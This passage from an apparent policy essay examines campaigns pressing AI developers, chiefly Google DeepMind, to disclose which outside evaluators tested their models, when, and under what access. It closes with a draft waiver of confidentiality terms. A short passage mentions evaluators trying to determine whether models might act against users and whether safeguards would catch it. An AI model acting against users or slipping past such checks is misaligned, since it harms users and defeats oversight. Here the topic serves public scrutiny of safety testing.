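PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive with the same three demands. Its signatories come from more than ten parties and include MPs, peers, two bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The third demand comes close to a demand for attestations, but only Google would have made the disclosures. The signatories did not ask Google to say which version each tester saw or whether its safeguards were on, or to let the testers confirm the dates.

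The letter also accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but this was only partly convincing. Google had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models. Its refusal to tell a journalist whether a government institute had taken part is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, so the 22-day delay, which the letter gives as a month, isn't clearly a breach. A strict deadline would also have a drawback, because a company that must publish on release day may rush its tests.

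Google wasn't unusually slow. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

### What Google disclosed afterwards

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply to the letter. Google said that its development process included safety checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after 25 March, but most readers would take the reply to mean that UK AISI tested the model before its release.

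Google also named three other testers to TIME: Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME did not report when these three had access.

Less than three months later, on 18 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, this time publishing safety results with the model. thezvi acknowledged the improvement but complained that the testers were unnamed. Google's safety report did not name them in its overview of outside testing. However, the launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode and mentioned early access for UK AISI. Its list of testers ended with "and more", and it gave no dates.

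Google told the Future of Life Institute that testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted three to five weeks, but did not name a tester. Readers have some testers' names from TIME but cannot match them to that duration.

The same survey answer shows why the letter asked for a definition of deployment. Google said that its testers had their deepest access to version "Preview 05-06", which presumably dates from 6 May, six weeks after the public release. If the three to five weeks also applied to that version, Google was calling some tests "pre-deployment" even though the public had been using that model line since March.

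Google's general statements can be just as hard to interpret. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that Google had partnered with UK AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". That statement is accurate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the institute received the model late.

The best evidence that the campaign had an effect is that Google answered a question in August that it had refused to answer in April. The improvements with Gemini 3 are harder to attribute to the campaign because Google had other reasons to prepare fuller reports. The EU Code had come out in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 in September. Google had also first mentioned outside testers in April, two months before the protest. It partly met the third demand by giving names without dates. None of its statements to the press or in the Gemini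 3 announcement included the definition or timeline the letter had asked for.

### Scorecards as pressure

An open letter usually targets one company, while a scorecard puts the same questions to many and prints their answers side by side, so readers can see which companies haven't answered. In the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of eight developers, the entries on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba consist of the words "Not Mentioned". The Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with "strong external testing" and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

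Two companies gave fuller answers in the late-2025 comparison than in the Institute's July survey. xAI, which had reported no independent testing in July, reported some for Grok-4. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, also cites third-party testing as evidence that the model was worse at hacking than a human professional. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had declined to name its evaluators in July but later said that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under China's industry ministry, had evaluated "general safety issues".

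This is weak evidence that the scorecard changed anything. The companies may have arranged more testing by then, and most of the new information went to the organisation that was grading them. A scorecard can also favour an answer that is harder to check. xAI's answer looks better than OpenAI's on duration alone, although OpenAI named testers whom readers could ask and xAI did not.

AI Lab Watch, a blog that began in 2024, compared companies' promises with their public record. For example, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, the post that wrongly omitted the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, cited OpenAI's February 2023 statement that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits. OpenAI had also said it would say more later that year, but the blogger believed it never had, apart from mentioning METR's work on GPT-4.

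The most direct response recorded in the post came from Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who pointed out the missing Gemini tests. The blogger then corrected the post, but the company didn't change anything. Google's commitment to involving third parties has also barely changed. In its 2024 safety framework, it committed to "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page now describes involving them "where required or appropriate".

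### Why ask for attestations

Attestations take a developer very little effort. Testing can be expensive, and the AI Lab Watch post quotes Anthropic saying its work with METR required "significant science and engineering support", but publishing the dates afterwards takes a few minutes. A company with something embarrassing to report has more to lose, but it can't reasonably refuse on the grounds of effort.

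Outsiders can also check whether a company has met a demand for disclosure. PauseAI needed only Google's documents to show that Google hadn't named its testers. Showing that Google's tests were inadequate would have required access to the model and a long argument about methods.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to demand disclosure. PauseAI wants to halt frontier model development, but many of the politicians who signed its letter presumably don't. Somebody who considered Gemini 2.5 Pro harmless could also have signed. Supporters of a campaign for a minimum testing time would have to agree on a number, which would be easier if they knew how long testers get now.

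### Objections

A developer could meet the demand and still choose evaluators who are unlikely to criticize it. Names and dates don't show how good a tester was, and a friendly consultancy with 20 days of access would look better in the disclosure than METR with ten. Publishing the names for every model helps a little, because readers could notice if a developer dropped an evaluator after a critical report. Fixing the problem properly requires someone other than the developer to decide who is qualified, as the EU's AI Office is trying to do.

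Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill also risk losing access if they speak. In a current dispute, covered in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026), Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models might act against users, or whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo evidently thought the complaint worth the risk, but it is too early to tell whether it will lose access as a result. Campaigners can reduce the risk by asking a developer to lift publishing restrictions on all its evaluators at once, so that publishing becomes routine and no evaluator stands out.

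A more basic worry is that disclosure will replace better testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the final checkpoint, so tests of that checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It is trying to become such an evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but its point about timing seems right. The Future of Life Institute published its index praising OpenAI's external testing in July 2026, the month of the attack.

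Publishing dates takes almost no staff time, so it needn't delay deeper access. But asking for dates may draw attention away from requests for deeper access. Politicians will sign only so many letters, and a company that has granted an easy request can claim to have dealt with the issue. An explicit attestation that the evaluator saw only the last checkpoint gives some protection against this, because the company then can't easily present the test as covering all of development.

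Publication could also make short testing periods look like standard practice, for example if every system card reported five days. Anthropic's recent cards give this some support. UK AISI had eight days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and then three working days with one of Claude Opus 4.6, so publishing the first figure did not prevent a shorter period the next time. But two models are too few to show a trend, and critics could complain about the three days only because Anthropic had disclosed them. Printing the EU Code's benchmark of 20 business days beside each figure would encourage readers to compare the figure with that benchmark instead of with the previous model's.

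### Three forms of the demand

Campaigners can demand disclosure from the developer or the evaluator, and can ask for the information itself or for permission to publish it.

| Form of the demand | What it would reveal | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discloses the access conditions | The developer's own account of names, dates and versions | Give ranges, report only the longest access, end the list of names with "and more", or call a public release experimental |
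| The developer waives the NDA for access conditions | Each evaluator's account, which readers can compare with the system card | Keep the testers unnamed, define the conditions narrowly, or hint that publishing is unwelcome |
| The evaluator refuses work without a right to publish the conditions | The same account, under terms settled before anyone knows the results | Hire a less demanding evaluator, or none |

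The British letter used the first form, which is the easiest to explain. But a company can partly satisfy it, as Google did in its response, by giving names in one place and a duration in another.

The third form puts the burden on the evaluator, which loses its chance to find a danger when it turns down a test. The public loses that chance too. If only METR refused, a developer could go to another evaluator. A joint refusal by METR, Apollo and SecureBio would be much harder to get around, because few organisations can do their work, but all three would have to risk their access at the same time.

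The second form asks the developer only for a waiver that lets evaluators describe their access themselves. At least one developer says it already allows something similar. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without its approval once a model is out. xAI reserves the right to review and possibly redact what evaluators publish. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests they run independently on the released model, but requires approval for work done under NDA before the release. A waiver would exempt statements about the conditions of access from that approval, while OpenAI would keep its control over the results.

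A waiver that campaigners could ask any developer to sign might read:

> When [Developer] first gives customers or the public access to a model, under any label, every outside organisation that tested the model or an earlier version of it may publish the following without [Developer]'s approval: (1) the first and last day of its access, the number of days it spent testing, and the number of testers; (2) the versions it received and when, the safeguards that were active, and the kinds of access and information it had; (3) anything it requested but did not receive; and (4) any payment it received, any right [Developer] had to review, delay or block its findings, and whether [Developer] used that right. This permission overrides the confidentiality terms in [Developer]'s existing and future agreements. It does not cover test results, model weights, training methods or the existence of other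 unreleased models. [Developer] will name these organisations in its system card and state how many others asked not to be named. [Developer] will not reduce an organisation's access because it used this permission.

The words "under any label" prevent a company from postponing the waiver by calling a public release "experimental", a label Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The word "customers" covers restricted releases. Google at first released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (30 September 2026). That release was not a deployment under PauseAI's definition, because the public couldn't use the model, but this waiver would have let Argon's testers publish their dates as soon as the first customer had access.

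The waiver would lift only the developer's restrictions, so UK AISI and CAISI might still need their own governments' permission to publish. Outsiders would also struggle to verify that a developer had kept its promise not to reduce access, since it could always give another reason for not inviting an evaluator back. The list of names in each system card would at least show them when an evaluator was no longer listed.
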